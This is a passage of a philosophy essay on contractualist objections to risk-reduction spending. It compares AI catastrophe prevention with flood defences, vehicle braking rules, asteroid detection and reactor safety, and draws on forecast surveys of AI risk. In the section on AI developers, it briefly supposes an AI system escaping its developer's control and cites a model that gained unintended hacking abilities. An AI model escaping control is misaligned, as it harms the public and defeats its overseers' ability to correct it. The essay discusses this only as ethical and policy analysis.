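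One of her replies is to accept the limitation, since the defence would at least justify the programmes that are most counterintuitive to rule out. But it is hard to believe that a 95 per cent chance of saving ten million people obviously justifies leaving patients untreated while a 70 per cent chance does not.

Her other reply is to adopt partial aggregation. A claim discounted by 30 per cent is still close enough in strength to a patient's claim to count, so the claims of everyone whom the disaster would kill can be added together. In the table, a 70 per cent chance of success requires 2,410 cities and means sacrificing 2,410 patients. The claims in favour of prevention then outweigh the patients' claims if the disaster would kill more than about 3,440 people.

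This reply is much better, and it defends more than the 70 per cent programme. If a claim counts whenever it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, a programme needs only a 10 per cent chance of success, and 211 cities are enough. But this also makes AI research easier to defend, because someone who grouped AI projects into a programme would no longer have to show that the programme was almost certain to avert a catastrophe.

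### Attaching a useless project to a good programme

Curran also points out that a project could be justified as part of a programme to which it contributes nothing. If a programme will almost certainly save many lives, it can still be justified after another measure is added, as long as the new measure doesn't cause so many deaths that we no longer expect the programme to save lives. The cost of the measure also must not give as many people equally strong claims against the programme as there are people with claims in its favour.

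Suppose that a flood programme is almost certain to save 10,000 people, and a minister adds a warning siren that nobody will be able to hear. The money for the siren could have saved ten patients. Ten is far fewer than 10,000, so the programme defence still justifies the programme with the siren. It justifies Arthur's donation to AI research in the same way, although that money could also have saved ten patients. The defence was supposed to justify flood walls without justifying that donation.

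Curran doesn't try to solve this problem and turns to the reliability defence instead. Requiring every project to contribute something wouldn't solve it, because Arthur's donation does contribute something. A stricter rule, that each project must be justifiable by what it adds to the others, would exclude every volcano project. Each one adds a 0.05 per cent chance of averting a disaster, and that same chance failed to justify the project in Natural Disaster.

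The minister could instead require each project to save more lives in expectation than the same money would save elsewhere. This rule would exclude the siren and keep the volcano defences. It would also allow Arthur's donation, which would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten if the money were spent elsewhere. The rule also relies on expected totals, which Curran says have no moral importance of their own.

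### What counts as one programme

Repairs are difficult because ex post reasoning does not by itself determine which measures belong to a programme. A city with one volcano has no programme to appeal to. If a national government with six such volcanoes counts only those, its programme has about a 0.3 per cent chance of saving anyone. If it also counts its flood walls or road safety rules, the programme is nearly certain to save lives, but the residents of the six cities are in the same danger either way.

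In Steuwer's case of the polluted water, moving the decision from the county to the state makes a permissible policy wrong. Moving the decision to a higher level has the opposite effect in disaster prevention, where it makes a wrong policy permissible.

Officials could group projects that share a budget or a method, but such groupings are often administrative accidents. A government shouldn't be able to make AI research justifiable by moving it into the civil defence ministry. It is more principled to group projects that are chosen in a single decision. A legislature that votes on a ten-year disaster budget is choosing a whole programme, and it can reasonably expect the programme to save lives. But an official later has to spend the money one project at a time, and each time there may be a patient like Donald whom the money could help instead.

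Curran acknowledges in a note that her defence depends on a group of actions being able to differ in moral status from the actions that make it up, which philosophers usually regard as a fault of ex post reasoning. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, rejects theories that sometimes forbid what is best in expectation for everyone in a group. He argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals may compose a dealing with a group. Hare's argument moves from permissible parts to a permissible whole, whereas the programme defence starts with parts that are wrong. But an official who funds 5,990 projects in turn has done nothing beyond funding them, and it is puzzling how she could act wrongly every time and still end up with a justifiable programme. Her decisions would also fail Frick's Decomposition Test, since none of them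 is justifiable when she makes it.

A programme can even lose its justification partway through. Suppose that each of 100 cities faces a 0.05 per cent risk of disaster every year. A plan to protect them all for 60 years has a 95 per cent chance of averting a disaster. If the first 50 years pass without one, the last ten have only a 39 per cent chance, and a strict contractualist would have to end the programme and treat the patients. She could avoid this by drawing up a new 60-year plan, but she could do that every year, and then she would never have to compare the programme's individual parts with treating the patients, although each part would lose that comparison.

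### Grouping AI projects

Curran anticipates that longtermists might group their own projects in the same way and argue that, with enough of them, one would probably succeed and save a great many people. She answers that each project changes the odds so little that impractically many would be needed.

Arthur's figures support her claim if each donation guards against a separate catastrophe. His donation has a one-in-two-million chance of saving anyone. Donations like his would have to protect about 1.4 million different countries, each from its own AI disaster, to have an even chance of averting at least one, and about six million to have a 95 per cent chance.

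The number of projects is a poor measure of what is practical, because a donor can divide one project into as many as she likes. The number of untreated patients is a better measure, and the difference is still enormous. Six million donations would leave 60 million patients to die, while a volcano programme with the same chance of success would leave 5,990 to die.

But many AI researchers' projects guard against the same catastrophe, rather than against separate catastrophes in six million countries. Curran suggests that several measures against a single hazard, such as flooding in one town, are like several tickets in a single lottery. If the lottery has N tickets, holding X of them gives a probability X/N of winning, and holding all N guarantees a win. This comparison overstates the measures' chance of saving anyone, because a lottery always has a winning ticket, whereas a hazard may never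 strike. Preventive measures save nobody unless the disaster would otherwise have happened, so their chance of saving anyone can't exceed the risk of disaster without them.

In Arthur's country, that risk is one in a million. Two donations that each reduced it by five in ten million would eliminate it, and a third would achieve nothing. Grouping therefore fails here for a different reason from the one Curran gives. It would be easy to assemble enough projects to remove the whole risk, but together they would still almost certainly save no one.

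A higher initial risk would change the result. If the country faced a 10 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe and each donation still removed a five-in-ten-million risk, eliminating the whole risk would take 200,000 donations. Two million patients would go without help, and the donations would have a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 million people. Pairwise comparison would still favour the patients, but a partial aggregationist who counts claims a tenth as strong as their competitors would favour the research by five to one. Whether a programme of AI research is impractical therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk each donation removes, neither of which can be determined by counting projects.

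Curran also notes that the success of one catastrophe project isn't independent of the success of others, because many of them share assumptions and models, though she doesn't think they must all succeed or all fail. If there is a 50 per cent chance that every project depends on the same mistake, a programme can't have more than a 50 per cent chance of success, however many projects it includes.

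### Rare disasters and unreliable remedies

The reliability defence avoids the question of what to group together, because it applies to individual measures. The chance that a measure saves anyone is the chance that the disaster strikes multiplied by the chance that the measure then works. Curran observes that either factor could make this chance small. Seismic design, which limits earthquake damage to buildings, reliably saves lives when an earthquake comes. It will probably save nobody this year, but only because a severe earthquake is unlikely. The same is true of evacuation plans for a city near a volcano. For far-future catastrophes, she thinks the chance of saving anyone is small mainly because the measures are unlikely to work, however likely the catastrophe is.

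Time helps in the first situation and not in the second. Suppose that a disaster has a probability p of striking each year and a measure has a probability q of working, and that a measure which works against one such disaster works against them all. The chance that it will have saved someone within T years is

q × (1 − (1 − p)^T).

As T grows, this probability rises towards q but never exceeds it. If a city has a 1 per cent chance of a severe earthquake each year, and strengthened buildings have a 95 per cent chance of saving lives when one comes, the chance that they will have saved someone is about 1 per cent after one year, 60 per cent after a century and 90 per cent after three centuries. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe that is bound to happen, its chance of saving anyone never exceeds one in a million, however large T is.

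Curran's argument relies on the assumption that a measure either works every time or never works. If an unreliable measure had a fresh chance of success on each occasion, its chances would accumulate too. The argument is therefore strongest against projects that depend on one uncertain theory about how to shape the future, since repeated attempts won't make a false theory true.

She calls it a peculiar result that an ex post contractualist can support some long-term projects. These must be reliable and do a lot for each person they help. Heikkinen gives an example of a project that is reliable but offers each person too little. Lisa can spend a million dollars on a life-saving treatment for one person, or set up a foundation that will operate for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. Anti-aggregative views favour the one person, although a foundation that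 treated serious illnesses might be different. Curran has a similar doubt about spending on research, health and literacy to bring human progress forward. Reaching each later stage of progress five years early might be worth a great deal in total but very little to any one person.

The AI research in Catastrophic Risk is not clearly unreliable. Arthur's donation would halve the danger, so it would have an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. The benefit is improbable mainly because the catastrophe is improbable. By Curran's test, the donation resembles seismic design more than an attempt to steer the distant future. It could still take an absurdly long time to save anyone. Even if the same one-in-a-million danger returned in every generation and the research never went out of date, the chance that it had saved anyone after a million lifetimes would be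 only about 32 per cent. The length of that wait is a reason to reject the donation, but rare natural disasters also involve long waits.

### Asteroids and reactors

Asteroid detection would work if needed, provided that deflection or evacuation followed, so the reliability defence seems to apply to it. However, Curran lists asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes alongside AI among the catastrophes that longtermists want to prevent.

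The difficulty is that 140-metre asteroids hit the earth only about once in 20,000 years. Even if the NEO Surveyor telescope found every one and engineers deflected them all, there would be only an even chance of saving anyone within about 14,000 years, and a 95 per cent chance within about 60,000.

For nuclear regulation, the result depends on which danger the regulator addresses. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill people nearby, and a better cooling system would certainly prevent it. Over 60 years, the system would have a 0.06 per cent chance of saving anyone, hardly more than the volcano project's. Installing it at 100 reactors would raise the chance to about 6 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if all 100 reactors ran for about 3,000 years, and they will close long before then.

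Protection against routine releases of radiation is much more likely to save somebody. Under the US regulator's assumptions, sparing each of 100,000 neighbours one millirem a year prevents about 0.058 expected cancer deaths a year. Because those deaths are independent, a filter that does this has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one person within about 52 years. An ex post contractualist could therefore justify the filter over the lifetime of one plant but not the cooling system, even if the cooling system would save more lives in expectation. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, the cooling system would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, nearly twice as many as the filter.

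### How long a period may count

These verdicts depend on the period over which the official adds up the chances. Seismic design fails along with the telescope if the period is a single year, but both succeed if it is 60,000 years and people maintain them.

Curran doesn't say how long the period should be, and another claim in the chapter makes the choice more awkward. She counts it in favour of ex post contractualism that it rules out measures against risks that are already very small. This gives contractualists an answer to Pascal's Mugging, Nick Bostrom's story about a mugger who asks for a wallet in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. But the risk from asteroids is also very small in any year or lifetime, so only a long period distinguishes a telescope that guards against them from the kind of project she is glad to exclude.

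The most natural limit is the life of whatever the money buys. An official who pays to strengthen a building buys protection for as long as it stands, and replacing it will take money that later patients also need. This limit is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but few measures would pass. A building that lasts 50 years has a 95 per cent chance of being hit by a severe earthquake only where one strikes about every 17 years. To justify seismic design elsewhere, the official has to count many cities or many generations of buildings together. She then relies on the programme defence again and has to say what belongs in the programme.

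She could also argue that she is establishing a permanent policy that later governments will maintain. That may be reasonable to expect for frequent disasters, but for asteroids it requires confidence about governments thousands of years from now. Suppose that each century has a 10 per cent chance of people letting their asteroid defences lapse for good. The chance that the defences will still exist when the first 140-metre object arrives is then only about 5 per cent, however long a period we count. Keeping a programme going for 14,000 years would mean reliably controlling the far future, which Curran doubts anyone can do.

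Counting a long period reintroduces only some kinds of aggregation. The official still appeals to somebody who will almost certainly die without protection, and a passenger on the late train would not have so strong a claim however long the period. But the official can be almost certain that such a person will exist only because she has added up small chances of disaster across many years. The chance of at least one disaster reaches 95 per cent when the expected number of disasters reaches three. The people who live through those years each gain very little from the protection, and many of them won't be born for centuries. Longtermists build their case from slight benefits of the same kind. Curran can reply that the official expects to save somebody and the longtermist doesn't. For asteroid detection, though, the official can expect this only by counting people as far in the future as those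 whom longtermists hope to protect.

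## Defences that do not depend on the size of the risk

A defender of the anti-aggregative view could distinguish dangers by their source rather than their probability. A nuclear plant exposes its neighbours to a risk they would not otherwise face, and the operator could end that risk by closing the plant. An asteroid strike is a natural danger that nobody imposes. If people have stronger claims not to be endangered than to be rescued, a plant's neighbours may be entitled to protection from a risk so small that nobody would have to pay to remove it if it were natural.

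Suppose a driver's brakes are wearing out, and the money for new ones could instead pay for treatment that would save Donald, the dying patient. Each pedestrian she passes would gain very little from the repair, so if she were only choosing whom to benefit, pairwise comparison would favour giving the money to Donald. But she can pay for his treatment and leave her car at home, though she may not pay for it and then drive with bad brakes. The pedestrians are asking her not to endanger them, rather than for a share of her money, and she can comply without spending anything. Donald may complain if she buys brakes instead of saving him, but the same complaint would apply to anything else she spends on driving, such as petrol.

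On this view, a government that requires reactor filters or automatic brakes is enforcing a duty that operators and drivers already have. The reductio works only if someone has a stronger claim that competes with the policy, and here Donald's claim competes mainly with the operator's wish to stay in business. The city under the volcano is different because no one is imposing the risk, so the only way to protect its residents is to spend money that could have saved Donald.

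### Why anyone may impose a risk

A right never to be endangered would produce the gridlock that Fried describes. Waisman observes in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* that most people tolerate the dangers of activities such as operating power plants if the people responsible take reasonable precautions. Contractualists have to explain why people tolerate these dangers and why their tolerance depends on the precautions.

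Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, asks how a person can reasonably accept exposure to a risk of some harm when she could reject having the same harm inflicted on her directly. The traditional explanation is that someone who inflicts a harm directly intends it, while someone who imposes a risk only foresees that harm may follow. Lenman finds it hard to justify giving intentions that much importance. One alternative he considers is the Aim Consistency Principle, which gives moral weight to the aims that an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. For example, an operator who cares only about profit still acts consistently with the aim that no neighbour falls ill if he fits every reasonable filter, but not if he leaves out a cheap one, however small each neighbour's risk may be.

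The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that people have a right against impermissible risks, even when no harm follows and they never learn of the danger, because a risk narrows a person's options. If someone sets a trap on a path, walking there is no longer an acceptable option, whether or not anyone knows about the trap. On his view, a drunk driver narrows other people's options in the same way.

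Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for the online law journal Jotwell, doubts that lost options are what matters. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of her choices more dangerous than the others. She still has a serious complaint, which seems to be about the danger of dying. A catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country resembles the sponge more than the trap, because no choice a citizen makes would protect her. Defenders of nuclear regulation need not settle this dispute, because on either account the neighbours' claim is against whoever endangers them.

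Oberdiek allows a risk if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that justifies the activity, given how the activity benefits and burdens them. This seems to let Amish farmers, who live beneath flight paths but never fly, veto aviation. He replies that we should consider all activities with the same risk profile together. The farmers benefit from some activities that are about as dangerous to other people as flying is, so they can't reasonably reject a principle that permits all such activities. Simons finds the reply promising but suspects that it reintroduces aggregation.

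### Paying the injured

Richard Endörfer develops the farmers' case in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit by falling debris, so about ten of them will be hit. One is a farmer named Jeb, who loses an arm. The philosopher Rahul Kumar holds that airlines may fly over people like Jeb if the airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure.

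Endörfer's argument that ex ante contractualists can't justify this compensation depends on when the airline pays. Suppose $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury. An airline could promise that sum to anyone it hits, or it could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two schemes have the same expected value for each person, and raising the advance payment to a dollar would give everyone better prospects than the promise does. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that his dollar had already compensated him.

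An ex ante contractualist could say that everyone has a general duty to help the injured. Endörfer answers that under this duty, Jeb either receives as much as he would from full compensation or ends up much worse off than he needs to be. If he receives that much, an ex post contractualist could permit air travel on the same terms, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of prohibiting less.

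Ex post contractualists can readily explain the compensation, because it removes the victim's reason to object. But people could still reject a principle that let someone load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, fire at a stranger's legs and pay for the damage, because of how it treats the stranger. Compensation is also impossible when the victim dies. If an activity is nearly certain to kill somebody, Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists may permit it only when a ban would cause more deaths, as it might with ambulances that ignore traffic rules. He accepts that this might mean keeping flight paths away from homes.

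Where compensation is impossible, Kumar's requirement of due care is the only protection left. This is a good argument for nuclear regulation, because a plant can cause fatal cancers. It also supports automatic brakes, at least for the sake of pedestrians, but it has little to do with seat belts, which mainly protect the people who wear them. It supports vaccination against measles and diphtheria, which an unvaccinated person can pass on, but not against tetanus, which doesn't spread between people. The argument doesn't support the NEO Surveyor telescope at all, so a defender who relied on it alone would have to cancel the telescope whenever a dying patient needed the money.

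### AI developers and the public

Identifiable companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a distinction between imposed and natural risks seems to put AI regulation alongside nuclear regulation. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, 2025) argues that people who make decisions about an AI system are ethically responsible for the risks they impose on others. People with no say in these decisions depend on those who make them, and are at risk of being dominated by them. One example is the self-driving taxi, which uses public roads.

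Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* describes a more dangerous system, a model called Mythos that found software flaws people had overlooked for decades. Its developer, Anthropic, had not intended to give it this ability. Anthropic built the model without notifying any regulator in advance, then judged it too dangerous for public release and decided alone how to handle the danger. On Lenman's principle, lack of intent would not excuse a developer who had neglected reasonable precautions.

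European law already treats developers as answerable for such dangers. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the duty's scope is legally uncertain. Ramakrishnan argues that if a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, American courts should let the injured person put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

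A developer could object that the danger comes from whoever misuses the model. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* opposes moving responsibility from companies to individuals, arguing that this hides systemic failures. The developer's objection has some force when a criminal misuses a model that the developer guarded carefully, but none when a system escapes its developer's control, because then there is no misuser to blame. A developer could also argue that AI will save lives, such as by speeding up medical research. If so, the case resembles Endörfer's ambulances, with claims against death on both sides. That would be a reason to let companies build AI, but a weak reason to let them omit precautions that would barely slow the research.

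Suppose a precaution would halve the one-in-a-million risk in Catastrophic Risk, and the developer could recover the cost by charging each customer $2. At the American value of a statistical life, the precaution is worth $6.60 to each citizen. Every citizen then has a stronger claim than any customer, so even a strict opponent of aggregation would require the developer to take the precaution. Arthur's donation would give each citizen exactly the same benefit. Her claim is the stronger one here because the alternative is saving each customer $2, not saving the lives of ten patients.

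Arthur, however, did not build the AI. The citizens can demand that its developers make it safe, but they can ask him only for help, as the patients do. The distinction therefore does not change Curran's verdict on his donation, but it gives her no argument against regulation. It also makes the remaining risk harder to justify to someone who wants nothing to do with AI. Oberdiek can tell the Amish farmers that they benefit from other activities with the same risk profile as aviation. That reply is harder to give for AI, because very few activities that benefit everyone carry a small chance of killing a whole population at once.

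### What a state owes its citizens

Governments tax people and restrict how they may protect themselves, so a citizen can reasonably expect her government to keep her safe in return. Strangers don't owe each other this protection. The difference helps explain why a rich country vaccinates its own infants against measles, even though a child who catches the disease in a poor country may be fifty times as likely to die of it.

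A government's special duties to its citizens may explain why it can fund their vaccines before treating patients abroad, but they don't explain why it may fund vaccines while one of its own citizens, Donald, goes untreated. Donald pays taxes too. If the government owes its citizens protection from disease and disaster, it presumably owes them medical care as well, and his claim to care is much stronger than anyone's claim to a slightly lower risk.

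A defender must also assume that public institutions may add up benefits in ways that individuals may not. James suggests something like this in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. In an example from Parfit, a health service could give forty more years of life to one person who would otherwise die at thirty, or extend many other people's lives from seventy years to seventy-five. James thinks she might have a claim of justice to something closer to a normal lifespan. He adds that the claim need not be decisive, because an institution's mandate can include concern for the total benefit.

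Five extra years of life is a large benefit, so it is unclear whether this permission extends to a one-in-175,000 reduction in a child's risk of death. If it does, it also covers AI. A legislature that can direct an agency to reduce road deaths can also direct one to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The 100 million people in Catastrophic Risk are living citizens of a single country. Their government would be protecting them from other people's conduct, which is one of the least disputed functions of government.

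A government's duties to its own citizens justify asteroid detection less well. Americans are about one in 25 of the world's people, so a US government that considered only those duties would count about four of the 91 asteroid deaths expected each year. Future people are also harder to include, although a government that builds a flood wall to last a century is already protecting citizens not yet born.

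This distinction does yield one consistent position, which separates donors from governments but treats the two hazards alike. A private donor has no public mandate and no special duty to the people whom AI research would protect, so Arthur might have to treat the patients even if his government may fund the same research. He would then also have to treat them instead of paying for volcano defences, which the government may build. Someone who accepts this position can keep Curran's objection to longtermist philanthropy but can't use that objection against public spending on AI safety.

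### Claims and the total good

The most direct way to defend the policies is to deny that individual claims are the only moral considerations. John concludes that even if ex ante contractualism can't provide a complete ethics of risk, it identifies considerations that any such ethics must include. Scanlon's own theory covers only the part of morality concerned with what people owe to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of that part lies in a relation of mutual recognition.

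Frick goes further and admits other principles within the part of morality that Scanlon meant contractualism to cover. Rüger discusses a version of Frick's mining case with 1,000 other miners instead of 100, so making the mine safer would save 20 lives in expectation. The ex ante view still favours rescuing the trapped miner, but Frick thinks we should let him die once the expected deaths reach some number, which might be higher or lower than 20. Frick concludes that contractualists must scale back their ambitions and also consider how an action affects people's well-being in general.

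Rüger objects that this move is ad hoc. Anyone whose theory gives the wrong answer could add the total good as a further consideration, including the ex post contractualists whom Frick criticises. They could say, for example, that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest claim but that paralysing one leg in each of a million children is too much harm to accept for the sake of saving about 1,000 lives. Unless a pluralist says when the total good is decisive, her theory can be adjusted to fit almost any verdict. This doesn't show that pluralism is false, since morality may not be systematic, but it does mean that a pluralist has to explain why the total counts for volcanoes and not for AI.

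She might try to separate them with a ratio. Suppose the total good overrides a patient's claim only if prevention would save at least ten lives in expectation for each patient left untreated. The volcano project would pass because it saves 5,000, while Arthur's donation would fail because it saves only five. But automatic braking costs about $1 million for each life it saves, so it would also fail unless the patient's treatment cost at least $10 million. If the NEO Surveyor telescope removed a quarter of the risk from asteroids for 80 years, it would save about 1,820 lives in expectation, at roughly $660,000 each before counting the cost of deflecting an asteroid. It would therefore fail unless the treatment cost at least about $6.6 million. A lower ratio would allow these policies, but a ratio of five to one would also allow Arthur's donation.

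Counting impersonal values makes AI catastrophe prevention easier to justify. If natural beauty and cultural goods can give a government reasons to act, the survival of the societies that create and enjoy them presumably can too. James notes that Scanlon allows the impersonal value of preserving the environment to strengthen a person's claim against its destruction. A citizen threatened by an AI catastrophe could likewise argue that her claim is stronger because much else of value would be lost with her. Once the total well-being of everyone affected counts, longtermists will ask why the total should exclude people who haven't been born.

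### What the patient can ask to see

A contractualist's best further reason concerns evidence. If officials may override the strongest claim for the sake of the total, the patient can at least ask how they know what the total is. Oberdiek holds that people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in terms they can justify to one another, based on what a reasonable person would have found out. A contractualist could extend this duty to risks that officials spend money to remove. Officials could show a patient the annual count of road deaths, or the surveys from which astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit the earth. For an AI catastrophe they have no such record, only arguments and forecasts about which informed people disagree. A patient might reasonably refuse to give up her life on the basis of an estimate that officials can't support.

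This reason depends on how well the evidence supports a risk estimate, rather than on the size of the risk. A well-supported estimate of one in a million could justify spending that a guess of one in a hundred could not. The reason also correctly favours asteroid detection over AI research, which the source of the danger and the duties of the state do not. Curran stipulates the risk in Catastrophic Risk, so the reason doesn't apply to Arthur as she describes him, but it would apply to a real donor in his position.

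It is less helpful to someone who opposes regulating AI. Oberdiek thinks that people who impose risks must describe them in the gravest way. A mine owner must consider the danger to miners and may not average it over everyone who lives in coal country. Simons asks whether the owner must also consider the greater danger to inattentive miners. Even on a modest reading of Oberdiek's requirement, someone who creates a danger can't choose the description that suits her. It would be strange if she could instead rely on the danger being unmeasured, especially when she is best placed to measure it.

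AI developers are often in that position. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage them from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. If a lack of evidence also excused them from regulation, they would have a second reason not to investigate. A contractualist who tells donors to wait for better evidence about AI can therefore still require developers to produce it at their own expense.

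## Applying the same tests to AI catastrophe prevention

Curran describes the numbers in Catastrophic Risk as contrived, and she doesn't need realistic ones to make her point. But anyone who uses her argument against real spending on AI has to replace those numbers with estimates and say whose lives are at stake.

### Living people and far-future people

The citizens in Curran's example are alive today, but they stand in for far-future people, whose claims she considers weak because nobody can reliably shape the distant future. That reason doesn't apply to the citizens themselves. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran allows that we can perhaps reasonably estimate the effects of our actions over a few decades or a hundred years, which would include an AI catastrophe in 2045. If someone who is thirty now has only a weak claim to protection from it, it must be because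 the danger is small or the available measures do little about it.

Far-future people's claims may also be weak because any particular future person is unlikely to exist. In the Rethink Priorities post, Fischer and his co-author discount each claim by the person's chance of existing. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew who the parents would be, the chance of any particular child would be minute. Curran doesn't rely on this point, since she assumes that future people have the same sort of claims as living people. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist have lost anything. Neither issue weakens the claims of the eight billion people who already exist.

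The same research might protect both living and future people. A donor may fund it for the sake of quadrillions of future people, but her motive doesn't make the spending unjustifiable to the patients if living people's claims are strong enough to justify it. If those claims are too weak, then on an anti-aggregative view the number of future people can't make up the difference. Whether AI catastrophe prevention passes therefore depends mainly on what it does for people now alive, and the estimates that matter most are those for the next few decades.

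### How likely a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives one of the most recent sets of estimates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave different answers for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a scenario of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

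| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

The table gives probabilities of a catastrophe, and one person's risk of dying in it may be lower. An event could meet the definition by killing slightly more than a tenth of humanity, so an average person's risk is between a tenth of the table's figure and the full figure. By 2050, that risk is between 0.1 and 1 per cent if progress is slow and between 0.5 and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The lowest of these numbers is 1,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in Catastrophic Risk, and the highest is 50,000 times that risk.

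Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. It also lists a scenario, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 0.01 per cent, and says that leaders of the main AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews.

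The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 of the survey's participants answered a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since her own estimate would then be the average of theirs.

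The organisers of a public event at Harvard University put a similar question to their audience, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. They attribute the gap largely to self-selection, because people worried about AI are more likely to attend. They had also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later.

These figures have weaknesses besides self-selection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the researchers' survey framed its question about extinction, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. They may therefore know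 how to build these systems without being experts in what could go wrong with them.

The surveys also cover different outcomes. Humanity could lose control of its future without many people dying, and someone who is disempowered has a different claim from someone who is killed. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AI catastrophes, so there is no way to check which group deserves more trust.

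Even so, almost none of these estimates are as low as one in a million. Someone who thinks real AI spending has the structure of Catastrophic Risk must either reject nearly all the estimates or argue that a donor can remove only a tiny share of the risk.

### What Fischer means by a basis point

Fischer takes the second route. According to the Rethink Priorities post, people commonly assume that work on extinction could lower the risk by one basis point, or 1/10,000. An absolute reduction would lower a 5 per cent risk to 4.99 per cent and raise each person's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000. A relative reduction would remove one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, lowering it to 4.9995 per cent and raising each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 200,000.

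Fischer and his co-author don't say whether they mean a relative or an absolute reduction of one basis point, but their argument requires a relative one. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million for an asteroid strike that causes extinction, and a risk that small can't fall by one in 10,000 in absolute terms. They also speak of "multiplying through" to reach very low probabilities, which makes sense only if the basis point is a fraction of the risk. Work on asteroids would then improve each person's chances by one in ten billion.

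At a 5 per cent risk, on the scale where a certain death counts as 1,000,000 units, a person has a claim of 100 units on the absolute reading and 5 on the relative one. Fischer's preference for bednets holds on both readings, because a child with a 0.3 per cent chance of dying from malaria has a claim of up to 3,000 units. But the AI work ranks slightly ahead of automatic braking on the absolute reading and close to the rotavirus vaccine on the relative one. Both figures depend on an assumption about how much good the work does, and the post offers no evidence for it.

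### AI, brakes and asteroids compared

Suppose that an AI safety measure lowers the risk that each person now alive will die in an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000), and that the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. How demanding this assumption is depends on the initial risk. If each person's risk were 5 per cent, the measure would have to remove one part in 500 of it. If it were 0.1 per cent, the measure would have to remove a tenth. If LeCun's scenario is correct, no measure could achieve this reduction, because the whole risk is smaller than one in 10,000.

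The table compares this measure with the American braking rule and the NEO Surveyor telescope, generously assuming that the telescope leads to a one-quarter reduction in asteroid risk.

| Measure | Gain to each American, in units | Chance that it saves anyone | American lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety measure | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 |
| Braking rule, one year | 1 | Practically certain | 360 |
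| Braking rule, 80 years | 85 | Practically certain | 28,800 |
| Asteroid telescope, 80 years | 0.26 | At most about 1 in 1,000 | 90 |

Over 80 years, the AI measure and the braking rule do nearly the same amount for each person and save nearly the same number of lives in expectation. The AI measure does about a hundred times as much for each person as the braking rule does in one year, but that compares a lifetime's protection with a single year's. The braking rule will certainly save people, however, while the AI measure has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of saving nobody.

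That difference is irrelevant to someone who judges by individual prospects. If a dying patient needs the money, her claim of 1,000,000 outweighs both a claim of 100 and one of 85. If nobody with a stronger claim needs it, each measure is justified whenever it costs each person less than it is worth to her. At the official American value of a statistical life, a one-in-10,000 reduction in risk is worth $1,320 to each person, so the AI measure could cost the country almost $450 billion and still be worth it to the average taxpayer. An ex ante contractualist can't accept the brakes on these grounds and reject the AI measure unless she disputes the assumed reduction in risk.

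Someone who reasons ex post can separate them, but she has to explain what to do about asteroids. The AI measure gives each person about 380 times as much protection as the telescope does. The chance of saving anyone is harder to compare. There is about a one-in-250 chance that an object 140 metres across will hit the earth within 80 years. If the telescope allowed people to avert a quarter of such strikes, its chance of saving someone would be at most one in 1,000, which is ten times the AI measure's chance. The true figure is lower because many of these objects would fall in the sea or on empty land. But the telescope is less likely than the AI measure to save anyone only if, when such an object is on its way, the telescope has less than a one-in-40 chance of making the difference between deaths and no deaths.

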